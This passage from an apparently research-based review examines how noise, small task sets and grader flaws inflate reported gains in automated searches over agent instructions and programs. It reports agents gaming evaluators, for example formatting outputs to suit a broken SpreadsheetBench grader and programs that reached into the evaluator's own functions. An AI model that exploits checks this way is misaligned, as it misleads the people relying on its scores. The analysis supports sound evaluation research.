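The reported gains from some searches were 10 to 40 points, far larger than the noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks, using three models. They read the instructions the searches had produced, chose the one that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added only that instruction to the starting agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with gains above 3 points, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

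The sentence usually adapted the agent to an evaluator flaw. In SpreadsheetBench, the released grader read formula cells without calculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% before the search and 64.6% after it. The original agent scored 62.5% when it was only told to write values instead of formulas. In LiveMathematicianBench, 85 of the 177 questions included an option saying that one of the other answers was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and that option was always the right answer.

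When the researchers repaired the flawed evaluations and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. Most of these flaws had denied credit to correct answers in an unexpected format. The agents had mostly learned to use the format the grader expected, which raised their scores without making them better at the tasks.

The audit also found large gains that weren't due to flaws. On HotpotQA, gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair because the agents had become better at retrieving documents. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, two scaffold methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The starting agent could remember only its last two steps, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. Any sufficiently large gain can therefore pass selection despite the noise, whether it comes from a flaw in the evaluation or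 a real improvement in the agent.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the one-sentence test is limited because they chose each sentence after reading the evolved agents. The test shows that one sentence could produce the gain, but not that the rest of the agent's instructions were worthless. The tests of candidate selection covered only Terminal-Bench, and no method changed the model's weights. The researchers also leave open whether their conclusions apply to program searches with deterministic scoring.

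### Luck in a small set of tasks

Running a candidate more times on the same tasks can't remove the luck of a task set that happens to suit it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied this luck in searches where language models rewrite their own instructions. They made the models' answers nearly repeatable and stored each result, so almost all the luck came from which tasks were in the set.

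Their model describes the measured gain of candidate k over the incumbent as

$$\hat{\Delta}_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k$$

where Δ is the true gain, c is an error that all candidates in the round share, and η is the candidate's own error. The shared error arises because the search compares every candidate with the same incumbent on the same tasks. Like the shared luck discussed earlier, it doesn't affect the ranking, but it can make all the candidates look better than the incumbent.

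If the true gains have standard deviation s and the candidates' own errors have standard deviation e, the best of K candidates has a measured gain that overstates its true gain by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

where κ is the average of the largest of K standard normal draws, or 1.03 for four candidates. The formula assumes normal distributions and a fresh set of tasks. If s is 3 points and e is 6, the overstatement is 5.5 points, and the winner is truly only 1.4 points better than the average candidate. With 16 times as many tasks, e falls to 1.5. The overstatement is then 0.7 points and the winner's true advantage is 2.8.

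Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before testing the effect. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen model wrote four new instructions, and the best one replaced the current one if it scored higher, a rule called greedy acceptance. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They ran each setting eight times and estimated true quality on 600 held-out items. The table shows averages in percentage points. Inflation is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

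| Model and task | Inflation, 16 selection items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B model, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

A larger set made the scores more accurate on every task, although the improvement on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. TREC was the only task where it clearly produced better instructions. The other tasks may have had little room for improvement, since most proposals after the first round made the instructions worse.

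The model predicted the average overstatement well for changes that the loops accepted in their first round. With 16 items, it predicted 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. In individual settings, though, it was wrong by several points.

### When a lucky incumbent blocks later candidates

Keeping a lucky candidate also affects later rounds. Suppose an incumbent with a true quality of 60% scored 70% by luck, and the search keeps that score for later comparisons. A new candidate with a true quality of 65% must score above 70% to replace it. With noise of 4.5 points, the new candidate has about a 13% chance, compared with 87% if the incumbent's recorded score had been accurate. A candidate whose shortcut raises its expected score to 77.6% would still have about a 95% chance.

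Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It weakens if later candidates benefit from the same luck as the incumbent, for example because they are similar and suit the same tasks. In their loops with 16 items, changes accepted after an earlier change overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average. The model for fresh task sets gave 9.7 points, so the incumbents' inflated scores may have reduced the overstatement in the loops.

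It is less clear whether lock-in made the loops miss any real improvements. By the later rounds, few proposals improved on the incumbent by more than the measurement error. When Hu and Tang drew new selection items in every round, which removes the incumbent's old advantage, the final gain was no larger. They tried this in only one setting, with three runs.

Searches by Zeng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. With one attempt per validation task, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored so highly by luck that no later candidate beat it, and the search stalled within four rounds. Over 16 runs, averaging 16 attempts per task raised the final agents' mean test score from 61.4% to 64.4% and the best agent's from 64.8% to 72.7%, but each comparison took 16 times as much computation.

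### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

Another response to noise is to demand more evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats each acceptance as a bet. The test runs the incumbent and the new candidate on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. It starts with one unit of wealth, multiplies it by 1.5 for each task that only the candidate solves, and halves it for each task that only the incumbent solves. The search accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins with no losses, or more if there are losses.

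If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the test stops. This guarantee covers each decision separately, so a long search can still accept some useless changes.

Shawn tested the rule on small Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 tasks. In one experiment, removing a harmful instruction from the starting prompt produced a large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% didn't help on a separate set of 120 problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement. Both methods produced the same final gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, PACE averaged 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but with five runs that difference could be due to chance.

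In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help. With greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while PACE accepted almost no changes and kept accuracy near its starting level.

Hu and Tang found no such benefit over whole searches. They compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules: a standard paired significance test, a rule that used earlier data on how often proposals help, and a rule that chose a candidate on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 items, the rule based on earlier data finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance. On TREC, the significance test gained 7.4 points less than greedy acceptance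 with the smaller model and 12.3 points less with the larger one. Hu and Tang tested PACE's published rule only on individual decisions, not over whole searches, so these results don't directly contradict PACE's findings.

The experiments also differ in which improvements were available. PACE was tested with either one very large improvement to find or no large one, and a strict test does well in both cases. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models often made several useful changes, so rejecting uncertain ones lost some of the possible gains. Shawn saw the same effect with a smaller planted improvement, where PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

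Stricter rules also tend to favour shortcuts over small real gains. In the example with noise of 4.5 points, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would require a lead of about 10.5 points. It would accept the real 3.4-point gain 13% of the time, down from 70% under greedy acceptance, but would accept the 17.6-point shortcut 87% of the time. Similarly, on 40 tasks, PACE would accept a shortcut that turned 12 failures into passes and broke nothing, but would reject a legitimate change that fixed five tasks and broke three.

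### Repeated tests compete with new candidates

On a fixed budget, every repeated test takes the place of a test on something new. Hu and Tang saw this trade-off when they gave GEPA a budget of 1,000 evaluations. With 256 validation items, it found only about three candidates and made a tenth as many attempts to improve the prompt as it did with 16 items. Its held-out gains were about the same, but the smaller set made its scores much less accurate. New searches that started from GEPA's own best programs and used 16 items reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

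A developer who mainly wants an unbiased estimate of progress can score the starting and current instructions on items that the search never used. Hu and Tang did this with 64 items, which removed the average bias in the reported gain and required about a tenth more evaluation when the search used 16 selection items. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but it was still about as large as the average gain.

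*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) measured how five language models divide a limited budget between testing new candidates and repeating measurements. The models ran simulated laboratory tests on protein variants and on a generated problem of the same form. On the generated problem, three models used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats and so missed better candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% on repeats and often chose a winner it had measured only once. Using its final round to re-test its top candidates would have recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by choosing the wrong one. These experiments didn't involve agent designs, but an agent search could also lose good candidates if it waits until the end to check whether high scores were due to luck.

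Some searches avoid the problem by scoring few candidates. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026), a brute-force search used noisy, low-compute evaluations to pick from thousands of transformations for image-recognition networks, while language models proposed pools of 10 to 270. On one combination of dataset and network, the low-compute scores had almost no correlation with performance after retraining, and brute-force search had the highest average selection score but the lowest average performance after retraining. The researchers attribute the language models' success partly to their smaller pools, but note that they would need to test small random samples from the brute-force pool to separate the effect of pool size from the quality of the proposals. If the errors were pure noise, the brute-force winners would be only average for their pool, so the language models may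 have proposed better candidates.

### Does less noise mean less risk?

Running each candidate more times reduces the effect of luck, but it also helps the search find repeatable flaws in the evaluation, so a less noisy evaluator does not necessarily make the search safer. The earlier decomposition, S = Q + B + ε, shows why. Suppose true quality (Q), undeserved credit (B) and noise (ε) are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 6 points. The table breaks down the average winner's score in a search over 30 candidates, measured relative to the average candidate.

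| Runs per candidate | True quality | Undeserved credit | Luck | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Unlimited | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 7.4 |

Averaging 16 runs instead of using one makes the score much more accurate and the winner a better agent, but it also nearly doubles the undeserved credit the winner gets from a flaw in the evaluation. The winner's true quality and undeserved credit grow by the same factor because averaging removes neither. The flaw accounts for about a tenth of the exaggeration in the winner's score with one run and nearly two thirds with 16.

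In this example, reducing the noise is still worthwhile because true quality rises too. But reducing noise can do harm if the shortcut makes the agent worse. Suppose 29 candidates are equally good, and a thirtieth uses a shortcut that adds 6 points to its score but lowers its true quality by 10. With 6 points of noise, the thirtieth candidate ranks first about 18% of the time. Averaging 16 runs cuts the noise to 1.5 points and raises that chance to about 96%, so the winner's average loss of quality grows from 1.8 to 9.6 points.

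SpreadsheetBench provides some evidence that noise can hide a small shortcut. Under the flawed grader, writing values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, and this behaviour emerged in all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano. After the repair, it still added about 6 points because the new grader couldn't evaluate some spreadsheet functions, but only 2 of the 12 agents evolved with that grader kept it. Zeng and colleagues point out that 6 points was only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, about the size of the noise. More agents would probably have kept the behaviour with a larger or less noisy evaluation, though the researchers didn't test this.

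Averaging over 16 attempts per task raised their scores on the test tasks, but those scores include any credit from flaws that the validation and test tasks share. The result therefore doesn't show how averaging affects the risk either. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the number of attempts and use a stricter grader to record true quality.

### Deterministic scoring in program searches

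Searches over ordinary programs can avoid much of this noise. If the evaluator is deterministic, the same program gets the same score every time, so it can't rank first because of a lucky run. Small real improvements can then accumulate over many rounds. This may help explain why program searches have made steadier progress than searches over agents, although Zeng and colleagues leave that question open.

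Deterministic scoring doesn't remove luck in the choice of tasks. The loops that Hu and Tang studied had nearly repeatable answers, but their scores were still 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items. *Feedback Over Form* recommends either averaging three to five runs or making the model's output deterministic, but the second option doesn't remove a candidate's luck, because an agent that happens to solve a difficult task in its one fixed run will get credit for it every time.

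Repeating the evaluation also doesn't remove the evaluator's flaws. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs for a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast. The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, while programs that exploited the evaluator typically exceeded 0.015. One of these searched the running code for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to compare solutions before returning the best. Running such a program again would only confirm its high score.

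The researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015. This filter works only if legitimate programs score below the limit and programs that use shortcuts score above it. It could discard a real breakthrough or keep a program with a weaker shortcut. A weak shortcut may do better under deterministic scoring than under noisy scoring, because without noise, an advantage of a hundredth of a point always ranks the program with the shortcut above an otherwise equal one.
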